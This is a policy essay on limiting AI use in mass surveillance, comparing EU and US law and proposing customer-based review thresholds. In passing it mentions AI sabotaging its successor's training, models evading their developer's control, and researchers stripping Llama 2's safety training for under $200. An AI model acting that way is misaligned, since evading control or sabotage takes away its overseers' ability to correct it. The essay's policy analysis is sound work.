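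The bans have a larger gap for text. The Act prohibits using biometric data, such as a photograph of someone's face, to infer their political opinions. No equivalent ban covers inferring those opinions from the person's messages, which is easier and probably more accurate. The Act's preamble justifies the ban on face scraping partly on the grounds that such scraping creates a "feeling of mass surveillance", but the ban doesn't cover scraping billions of posts. Legislators seem to have written these clauses mainly with cameras in mind.

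EU data protection law covers some of what company frameworks leave out. It gives political opinions special protection and allows police to process information about them only when strictly necessary. The AI Act leaves those rules in force.

One clear advantage of the Act over company usage policies is that its exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover banned or high-risk uses (text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A police force that runs an open-weight model on its own machines still has to obey the bans, even though the developer can't see how the force is using it.

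### The national security exclusion

The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion holds "regardless of the type of entity", so it can cover a private contractor as well as an intelligence agency. It removes both the bans and the high-risk duties. An intelligence service could score a whole population's loyalty or identify every face at a demonstration without breaching the Act, if it used the system only for national security.

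In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that the exclusion is narrower than it looks. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that national security exempts member states from EU law only for purely governmental activity. If they involve private companies, for example by requiring internet providers to supply data, EU law applies. On this reading, data protection law still covers much of what intelligence services do, even where the AI Act does not.

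| Who reads the messages | AI Act's bans and high-risk duties | EU data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| A police force investigating crime | Apply | Applies |
| An intelligence service, using only data the state collected itself for national security | Excluded | Excluded |
| An intelligence service, using data from phone companies | Excluded | Applies, on the court's 2020 reasoning |
| An intelligence service and a police force sharing one system | Apply | Applies |

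The last row may matter most, because intelligence services and police increasingly work together. A supplier that wants to sell to both would need a version that complies with the Act. But there is no common definition of where national security ends and ordinary public security begins. The court has tried to distinguish them by how serious and specific a threat is, but that test is hard to apply to a system that monitors everyone before any threat exists. Vogiatzoglou expects some governments to stretch the exclusion, and cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a bad precedent.

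So the protection depends largely on somebody bringing a case, and people rarely know that an intelligence service has read their messages. Such a case succeeded in 2021, when the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. The court applies a separate treaty that has no general exclusion for national security. Its ruling came eight years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, and the court still accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk if they have adequate safeguards.

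The Act also applies only to systems that are sold or used in the EU, or whose output is used there, so it does not protect most people under surveillance in Mali or Xinjiang.

### Could surveillance count as a systemic risk?

The exclusion refers to AI systems, not general-purpose models, so a developer that sells a model commercially in the EU appears to keep its duties on systemic risk even if an intelligence service is among the customers. The rules for models may therefore be important for uses that the bans do not cover.

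Most developers that follow those rules rely on the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Under its safety chapter, developers must always assess four named systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They must also compile their own list of other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decide which are systemic.

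The second list can cover surveillance, because the examples that developers must draw on include privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes and the concentration of power. The Code also treats several features of mass surveillance as possible sources of risk, including a model's ability to process large volumes of data and capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". The Code gives more weight to a risk if it is hard to reverse or grows with the number of people a model reaches.

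Before a risk on this list counts as systemic, however, it must have three essential characteristics:

1. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, which can include harm to fundamental rights or society.
3. Its impact can spread at scale as other businesses build on the model.

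Mass surveillance could plausibly meet the second and third conditions, but the first is a serious obstacle. If a cheap model can sort a country's messages by political opinion, the risk isn't specific to frontier models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting asked the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier, and said they had expected the duties to cover about 5 to 15 companies.

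A developer could answer that privacy risks can presumably qualify, since the Code lists privacy as an example. That argument is strongest for tasks where better models still make a large difference, such as building a surveillance platform or investigating thousands of people in depth, and weak for bulk translation and classification. A company that took the Code seriously could therefore assess part of the danger from surveillance, but probably not the part that depends on ordinary capabilities.

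Another provision could weaken even that assessment by letting a company reduce its testing, including outside evaluation, if a new model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". Models already on the market when the Commission published the Code in July 2025 can serve as references, unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. Those models could already read messages in bulk. A company that compared its new model with one of them might find no material change, even though no one had ever assessed either model for surveillance.

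Civil society groups criticised this weakness while the Code was still a draft. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that discrimination and privacy were missing from the main list of risks, even though the Act's preamble mentions both. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), organisations complained that the draft listed fundamental rights only for information. The final version goes further by requiring developers to draw on these examples when they compile their own lists of risks, but it still names none of them as a risk that every developer must assess.

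No developer appears to have published an assessment of mass surveillance as a systemic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its approach under the Code, covers only the four named risks. OpenAI says the list reflects what the framework "currently" addresses, so it could add others. Developers also send fuller reports to the Commission's AI Office, and a developer may have considered surveillance in one of these and rejected it without the public knowing.

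### Fifty deaths in a single incident

American state laws on frontier AI define the danger more narrowly. The text of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) treats a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could foreseeably play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property losses of over $1 billion, through "a single incident". In that incident, the model also has to do one of three things:

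- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

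The earlier example of a government that flags 100,980 people shows what the single-incident test leaves out. Suppose the police arrest 100 of them a day, and 2% of those arrested later die in custody.

- 100,980 people ÷ 100 arrests a day = about 1,010 days
- 1,010 days × 2 deaths for each day's arrests = about 2,020 deaths

The campaign kills about 40 times as many people as the test requires, but each day's arrests lead to only two deaths. If each arrest or each day of arrests counts as a separate incident, no incident comes close to the threshold, although a bomb that killed 51 people would exceed it.

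The bill's drafting history makes it harder for a lawyer to argue that the whole campaign is one incident because one system produced the list. An earlier version, described in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A campaign of arrests fits "course of conduct" well, but legislators left those words out of the final law. Even the earlier version would have required a dangerous capability and more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

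Even if a court accepted the lawyer's argument, the model would still have to do one of the three listed things. Sorting messages is not one of them, and unlawful imprisonment is not one of the listed crimes. An officer who approved each arrest would probably also count as meaningful human oversight. If the prisoners survived unharmed, their lost income might not count as damage to property, however large the total.

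Both states also exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so even a deadly federal surveillance programme would fall outside the definition if it complied with federal law. Both laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Llama 3.1 8B, the model named in the Peer Review code, was trained with far fewer.

There are good reasons for a narrow test. A regulator can establish fairly quickly that more than 50 people have died in an explosion, whereas attributing years of repression to one model would be slow and contentious. California's legislators also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, and acknowledged that models behind the frontier might need further legislation. But the annual review they created covers only the definitions of frontier models and developers, not the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's regulator, by contrast,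 can recommend changes to any part of the law in annual reports that start in 2028.

### Government purchases of personal data

Whether an American agency's surveillance is lawful often depends on how the agency got the data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. The ruling did not address purchases, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think it needed a warrant to buy location data and use it for intelligence purposes.

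A 1986 federal law limits when phone and internet companies can give customer records directly to the government, but it doesn't generally stop an app developer from selling location data to a broker, who can then sell it to an agency. Amodei described this gap in the dispute with the Department of War, and it is why the department's demand for "any lawful use" mattered so much.

The main bill to close the gap is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would require law enforcement and intelligence agencies to get a court order before obtaining many such records from brokers. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The broader Government Surveillance Reform Act, introduced in 2023, combined similar limits with changes to foreign intelligence surveillance. Montana did enact a limit in 2025, restricting its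 state and local agencies from buying sensitive electronic data without legal process.

The Biden administration opposed the House bill, arguing that foreign governments and private companies could still buy the same records while American agencies could not. This is a fair objection to restricting only the government's purchases, and a reason to regulate brokers more strictly too. But a foreign company that buys an American's location history cannot arrest that person, so limiting the government's access would still protect people from the most serious consequences.

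A warrant requirement would work whatever model the agency used, because access to data is the main constraint on collection. It would also tighten existing AI contracts automatically, because a use that Congress had prohibited would no longer be a "lawful use". It would do less about records agencies already hold, such as tax files and driver's licence photographs, which they could still link with AI unless other laws prevented it.

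### Does use-based law make company thresholds unnecessary?

The case for relying on law is strong. Mass surveillance depends on data and on officials' powers, and laws can limit both. Laws also cover the old software and simple rules behind much of the documented repression, which no AI company's threshold could apply to. And elected legislators have a better claim than company executives to decide what the police may do.

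The governments that write the rules for surveillance are also likely to conduct it. According to Verfassungsblog, EU member states had sought a broad national security exclusion in another privacy law before legislators put an almost identical one into the AI Act. Member states also advise on whether to expand the Act's bans. The European Commission's first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), records that most member states present at a consultation saw no need to change the list. Their explanation was reasonable, since enforcement had not yet begun and there was little experience to judge, but the bans also restrict their own police forces. The Commission also consulted the public and examined databases of AI incidents, which are a poor guide to secret surveillance.

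Use-based law works best where courts are independent and people can find out what the police are doing. It offers little protection when the government can ignore it, as in Mali, where a consultant had the warrant requirement removed from Lakana 360.

Governments can influence company thresholds too. OpenAI says it may draw on feedback from the US government when it identifies severe risks, which makes sense for biological weapons but is awkward for domestic surveillance. A government can also pressure a company directly, as the Anthropic dispute showed. Still, a company's ability to refuse adds a second decision that the government does not fully control.

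State laws might also give such a refusal more force. California and New York require large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, and New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a company added a surveillance commitment to its framework, a regulator might be able to enforce it, but this is uncertain because both laws define a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, which doesn't include surveillance. The laws require developers to publish only "generally applicable" usage restrictions, so a company need not reveal special terms for one agency.

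Laws that regulate how AI is used make it unnecessary to withhold every model that can translate or classify text, but a company still has to decide whether to supply a particular government, especially when the customer is an intelligence service that the law exempts or a state whose courts can't restrain its police.

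## Should thresholds depend on deployment context?

Before a company supplies a police force, it needs to know what powers the force has, whose data it will process and whether a court supervises it. A capability threshold covers none of this, but a usage threshold could. Existing frameworks already contain parts of a usage threshold, although the companies wrote those parts with other dangers in mind.

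### Context in the existing frameworks

Thresholds for weapons assume a particular kind of user. Anthropic's thresholds describe someone with a basic technical education, or a team with millions of dollars. In March 2025 Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", so a framework has already treated governments as a source of danger. But evaluators use these hypothetical users to decide what to test, and the company doesn't compare them with its actual customers.

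Sometimes it isn't clear which user the company has in mind. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives the example of a model that can automate attacks on well-defended targets. It may be able to do this for a novice or only for an expert, and evaluators who test it without experts may underestimate the risk.

Anthropic's row on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings depends on how a model is deployed. Its trigger includes how heavily people rely on the system and what sensitive assets it can reach, so a model that the row doesn't cover as a public chatbot could be covered when it is used to check its successor's training. The safeguards also depend on the setting, and include restricting the system's access and reviewing the code it writes. A row for surveillance could keep the conditions on reliance and access, but address abuse by the people who deploy the system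 instead of sabotage by the AI. It might cover, for example, any system that a state agency relies on to choose people for investigation and that can reach records on a large population.

OpenAI reassesses an existing model when deployment conditions change significantly. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), releasing the weights, and adding major features. All of these affect what people can make the model do, and none is a change only in who uses it, such as selling the unchanged model to an interior ministry. The rule also applies only to deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, which mundane capabilities never do.

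Both companies also vary their safeguards according to how much they trust the user. In October 2024, Anthropic began to accept access controls and monitoring in place of intensive attack testing for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users, but it kept the testing requirement for systems open to everyone. OpenAI accepts "trust-based access" as one argument that a dangerous model is safe to deploy. It can support that argument with identity checks, established customer relationships and usage rules written for particular customers.

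Identity checks work well for biology, where a known university laboratory is a safer customer than an anonymous account. For surveillance, they can make a dangerous customer look safe, because they establish who the customer is but reveal little about what it will do. A national police force passes an identity check easily and may have a long relationship with the company, yet it is one of the few customers that can detain thousands of people.

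Google DeepMind can consider "the scope of the deployment" and the likelihood of misuse in its safety cases. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives it a score of 25% for how it specifies the deployment safeguards for its thresholds.

### Does risk belong to the model or its setting?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying how and where people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful file or web page. The email itself may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harmful part is the file or page, which the model has no access to, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

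The argument fits surveillance even better, because a phishing email is meant to deceive someone, whereas a correct label on a post about the government may be useful to a historian or to the secret police. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but a label saying that a post criticises the president is not such material.

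Older branches of safety engineering routinely start from the setting where a system will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how engineers assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. It contrasts this "downstream" safety with "upstream" work on frontier models, where researchers examine, for example, whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes a similar comparison with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no test for a generic vehicle that might serve as a plane, a boat or a school bus.

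Rules centred on the model also leave it unclear who is responsible for what happens later. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems while they run, cites legal research that finds this gap in the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Some people who work on technical safety also set surveillance aside from the start. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), for example, includes it among the harms that technical means alone cannot address. A usage threshold is a business rule, so a company can adopt one without first solving a research problem.

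#### The case for capability triggers

*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Later events support this view. Narayanan and Kapoor judged that openly released models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws. Yet in August 2026, about two weeks before releasing Astra, OpenAI reported signs that the model's hacking ability might be Critical. An ability that rare is worth knowing about before release, regardless of who the customers are.

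A capability test can give this warning before anyone has misused the model. It also doesn't depend on the customer's honesty, and its result still holds if someone steals the model. A usage trigger has none of these advantages. A customer can lie about its plans, or buy a model for translating tourist leaflets and later use it on intercepted calls.

Capability results are also easier for outsiders to check. Pistillo cites a British government recommendation that companies define thresholds so precisely that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. Observers are unlikely to agree on whether a ministry will abuse a model, but they could agree on whether it has the power to arrest people and how many people's records it holds. A workable usage threshold would therefore use such facts to trigger a review and leave the judgement about abuse to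 that review.

Knowing the customer is a much more realistic safeguard against surveillance than against biological weapons. One terrorist among millions of anonymous users could be enough to cause a biological attack, and no company can vet millions of people well enough to exclude that one. Safeguards against biological weapons therefore have to start from what the model can do. In the case of surveillance, a country has only a few agencies that can both monitor the population and arrest people, and most of them are publicly known. A company often knows it is dealing with one because there is a contract, though there are exceptions, such as the consultant in Mali, who had an ordinary subscription.

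### One model, three customers

Suppose three organisations buy the same model to sort text by topic and political opinion. A newspaper uses it to index old articles, a police force uses it on the messages of 500,000 people, and a ministry uses it on those of 10 million. The police and the ministry each flag 1% of the people they cover. The police check each flag and must satisfy a judge, and they wrongly detain 0.1% of the people they flag. The ministry makes arrests on suspicion and wrongly detains 10% of those it flags.

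| | Newspaper archive | Police force | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People monitored | 0 | 500,000 | 10 million |
| People flagged | 0 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of those flagged who are wrongly detained | None | 0.1% | 10% |
| Wrongful detentions | 0 | 5 | 10,000 |
| Risk to each person monitored | None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A capability test would give the same result in all three cases. The ministry nevertheless causes 2,000 times as many wrongful detentions as the police. Its larger population accounts for a factor of 20, and its readiness to detain people accounts for a factor of 100:

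- 20 × 100 = 2,000

The rates are invented, and in a real case the number of people covered might matter more than the agency's conduct. But the example shows that counting those people is not enough to estimate the harm. If the ministry adopted the police force's procedures, it would wrongly detain 100 people instead of 10,000, with the same model and the same number of people covered. If it kept its own procedures but used a better model that flagged half as many people, it would still wrongly detain about 5,000.

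Counting only the wrongful detentions also leaves out some of the harm. Besides wrongfully detaining five people, the police force reads half a million people's messages, and many people would object to that even if it detained nobody by mistake.

### Four designs for a context-based trigger

#### People covered or records linked

Under the first design, the company requires extra safeguards when a system makes judgements about more than a set number of people, say one million, or when it links records about them from several databases. Linking should be a separate trigger because a tax file and a phone record reveal more together than separately. A smaller system that links many sources may be more intrusive than a larger one that reads only public posts.

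The customer would have to declare how many people the system covers and where the data come from. The company could check this against the volume of text it processes and the number of separate identities in the customer's files. A system that crossed the limit would need a written assessment of its legal basis, a log of every search, human checks on flags before anyone acts on them, and an outside audit. By counting people across the whole system, the company would also catch a project that divides its work among several models. Kasirzadeh warns that testing each model separately would miss such a project.

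The simplest way to get around a numerical limit is to divide the population. Ten regional offices that each cover 900,000 people would stay below a limit of one million. The company could add up all the projects under the same authority, but it would need to know which projects those were.

A numerical trigger also flags customers with legitimate uses. A newspaper archive may name several million people, and a national cancer registry has good reasons to link medical records on a very large scale. Yet the police force in the example would avoid review. The count should therefore exclude people who are only mentioned in a text, and crossing the limit should lead to questions rather than automatic refusal.

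#### Review of state agencies

A company could instead review every customer that has the power to detain, punish or secretly monitor people, even if the project covers few people. The review would also have to apply when such a customer buys through a contractor or reseller.

Reviewers would look at the agency's legal powers, the courts or inspectors that supervise it, its record, and the particular project. Much of the evidence is public, in statutes, court judgments and human rights investigations. Reviewers could then approve the sale, limit it to certain tasks, require logs that an independent inspector can read, or refuse. If the company follows the example of Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, it could add this procedure to that review. The company would have to repeat the review when a government changed or a court lost its independence.

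An agency that expects to fail could use a private company as a front, or have a consultant open an ordinary account. Declarations about the final user would expose some of these arrangements and give the AI company grounds to end the contract if they proved false. They would not have caught the consultant in Mali, so the AI company would still need investigators to search ordinary accounts for surveillance work.

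#### Outcomes

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer using an outcome-based threshold specifies an unacceptable outcome, writes scenarios in which someone could use a model to produce it, and tests whether the model would uniquely enable one of them. The Forum sees this as a way to handle abilities that have both good and bad uses.

For surveillance, the outcome might be the imprisonment of more than 1,000 people for their political opinions. A company could also limit the risk to each person, which matters in small places. If a regime wrongly detains one in every 100 people in a town of 50,000, it detains 500 people, which is below the first limit even though everyone in town probably knows somebody who was taken. Khlaaf and Myers West trace the distinction between total and individual risk to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr also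 observed that people may consider one person disabled for a year worse than 365 people disabled for a day each, so a threshold for detention would need to account for how long people are held.

The evidence would come from tests of the whole process, like the synthetic town described earlier, and from what is known about the customer's past conduct. Outsiders should run such tests for a reason Narayanan and Kapoor give. A developer that builds the most effective misuse system it can may have to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model fit for misuse, so it has an incentive not to run them. If the scenario proved realistic, the company would withhold the model from that use, or suspend the customer if detentions began later.

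The word "uniquely" would make this design useless for mundane capabilities, because no single product uniquely enables the outcome if a free model can also sort messages. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that comparing each new model with earlier AI can gradually normalise risks people would not otherwise tolerate. A company could avoid this by asking whether its model would contribute materially to the outcome, compared with a world without AI. A government could still get round the threshold by hiding arrests or attributing them to ordinary police work.

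#### Tiered access

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that regulators, rather than developers, decide who may use which systems. Tier 1 systems are for learning, and people can use them anonymously and download the weights. Tier 2 is for research, development and business, with more registration and monitoring as capability rises. Tier 3 covers frontier systems and the most consequential uses. Only vetted organisations can use Tier 3 systems, their use is fully logged, and their access can be revoked.

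A regulator would give each system a score from 1 to 3 for its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of error or misuse in its domain (D), and its declared use and safety record (S). The highest score determines the tier:

- T = max{T(C), T(A), T(D), T(S)}

Under this rule, context can raise a system's tier but never lower it. A weak text classifier might score 1 for both capability and autonomy. If a ministry wanted to use it on the population, the regulator might score its domain 3. The declared operational use in that domain would also score 3, so the system's tier would be max{1, 1, 3, 3} = 3. The developer's evidence would be capability tests, the declared purpose and the system's incident history, all of which the regulator would audit.

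As written, though, the proposal might not cover this case. Toh and Jain's examples of high-consequence domains include defence, aviation, financial markets and mass communication, but not policing or domestic surveillance, so a regulator would have to add them. Vetting would also have to check more than whether an organisation is real and responsible for a legitimate function, because a ministry would pass that test.

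The easiest way to avoid the restrictions is to download a Tier 1 model without disclosing the intended use. These models are open to everyone and good enough to sort messages. Toh and Jain acknowledge that their system would concentrate frontier capabilities among fewer users. If those users included interior ministries but not the journalists and lawyers who investigate them, tiered access could strengthen the state against its critics.

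#### Applying the designs

The table applies each design to the three customers. The scale trigger is one million people, and the outcome threshold is a 1 in 10,000 risk of wrongful detention for each person monitored.

| Design | Newspaper archive | Police force | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | No trigger, if people merely named in articles don't count | No trigger | Trigger |
| Review of state agencies | No trigger | Trigger, probably followed by a sale with conditions | Trigger, probably followed by refusal |
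| Outcomes | No trigger | No trigger | Trigger |
| Tiered access, with policing added to the domains | Tier 1 or 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |

Reviewing customers that are state agencies looks like the best starting point. The company can usually check whether a customer is a state agency before it signs a contract, and this test separates the newspaper from the police without anyone having to predict the number of detentions. The number of people covered could then determine how thorough the review should be. Outcomes are harder to use in advance, but they would help the company decide when to suspend a customer.

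A company can add thresholds based on deployment context and still keep its capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how developers might combine different kinds of threshold, but an obvious way is to require safeguards when either kind is crossed. A weak model would then need a review if a secret police force wanted to buy it, and a model that could help make a pathogen would need safeguards for every customer.

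### Objections

#### Developers can't see what customers do

This objection is strong on classified networks but weaker elsewhere. A company that hosts its own model can see far more than one request. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that detecting misuse afterwards is much easier than training a model to recognise it, because investigators can examine together hundreds of requests from an account and compare them with outside events.

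However, the company will not be able to identify a surveillance system from volume alone. In the earlier example, reading a whole country's messages cost about $1.3 million a year, and plenty of ordinary businesses could have a bill that size. The company would also need to consider who the customer is and what kind of data it sends.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends looking beyond developers to the companies that host models for others, which can count downloads, queries and users even when the developer cannot. It cites an index in which developers averaged 15% for transparency about the effects of their models after release, the lowest average in any area.

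The California report also recommends a system for reporting harm after deployment, like those for vaccines and vehicle defects. Legislators would have to decide which events to report, who must or may report them, what the reports should contain and who receives them. For surveillance, the agency responsible and the person arrested are unlikely to send many reports, but defence lawyers, prison inspectors and engineers might. In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports on aviation safety, and a similar channel could protect people who report on police software.

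Employees might need legal protection too. According to the California report, many whistleblower laws cover only breaches of the law, so they might not protect an employee who revealed that a company had waived its own surveillance rule for a lawful customer.

Information from these sources would arrive late and leave out a great deal. But a usage threshold triggered by the customer's identity can take effect without them, because the company questions the customer before the sale.

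#### Monitoring customers is itself surveillance

If a developer stored every prompt from the ministry in the example, it would hold a second copy of 10 million people's messages. If it examined the newspaper's prompts as closely, it might discover confidential sources. Safeguards against surveillance could then create another surveillance system, run by a private company, whose data could be stolen or obtained by court order.

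This is a good reason not to inspect every customer's content. It is a much weaker reason not to review contracts with state agencies, since that review requires documents about the agency, not anyone's private messages. After the sale, the company could ask for totals, such as the number of people searched and the share of flags that officers rejected. The customer could keep the detailed logs under seal, and an independent inspector could examine a sample. An inspector who samples 200 of the ministry's 100,000 flags each month would have a good chance of noticing that officials approve nearly all of them without reading the evidence.

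A determined agency could falsify the totals or run a second system without logs. The inspector therefore needs the right to visit without notice, which a government is unlikely to grant to a foreign company. If the government refuses, the company can treat the refusal as evidence in its review.

#### A wider scope dilutes attention to mass-casualty risks

The companies want their frameworks to concentrate on the worst risks, and their experts and board members have limited time. If arguing about a city's cameras causes a company to lose track of a model that can help start a pandemic, the wider framework has made people less safe.

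Reviewing customers need not dilute capability testing much. A company tests capabilities when it develops a model and would review customers when it sells one, using different staff. Virologists, for example, would not help decide whether a police force answers to a court. A company with 60 police and intelligence customers that reviewed each every two years would carry out 30 reviews a year, and none would delay a model's release for everyone else.

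Senior managers would still have to decide the hardest cases, possibly during an emergency like the one over Astra. A separate committee with authority to refuse a contract would reduce the problem. The objection is much stronger against treating every social harm as a catastrophic risk than against adding one narrow trigger.

#### Companies have no right to judge governments

Some critics of the AI companies hold a view similar to the D.C. Circuit's, that elected officials should balance the risks of new technology. Khlaaf and Myers West support judging AI systems in context but object to letting the companies decide how much risk is acceptable. They cite Starr's view that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, and the public's representatives then decide how much to tolerate.

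That objection applies equally to the existing frameworks. OpenAI set its own threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths, and no legislature approved the figure. If a company may refuse to help build a weapon until governments act, anyone who would deny it the same discretion over political policing needs a further reason.

A company that refuses to supply a police force is judging an institution as well as a product, and that judgement could easily be biased. An American company might refuse a small foreign government but supply a powerful American agency with similar plans. Published criteria would make such bias harder. The company could ask every state customer the same questions, such as whether a court authorises searches and whether people can challenge a decision, and report how many customers it refused.

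Toh and Jain would give the decision to independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes. These have more public authority than a company, but many are part of the government whose police they would be judging. An international body would be more independent, but governments would be slower to accept it. Until one exists, a company can't avoid the decision, because signing the contract is itself a choice.

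#### Open-weight models escape all of it

A developer can't monitor a downloaded model, cut off access to it, or rely on its safety training. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. This would cover a security service that rents an open-weight model from a cloud company, but it would not constrain a ministry that runs the model on its own machines and controls the officials who enforce the rule. Developers could assess how new weights might be used for surveillance before releasing them, since OpenAI already treats such a release as a change in deployment conditions. But a ministry that only wants to sort messages can keep using models that have already been released.

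The objection therefore holds for bulk reading, which no company threshold will prevent. It is weaker for building a surveillance platform or investigating thousands of people in depth, where better models still save time and avoid mistakes. The operators in Anthropic's cases had free alternatives and often chose Claude anyway. A ministry that fails a review may turn to a weaker model and need more engineers, more time and more people who might refuse or talk to a journalist. How much protection the review provides depends on the gap between the best hosted models and the best downloadable ones, which developers of open-weight models could close.
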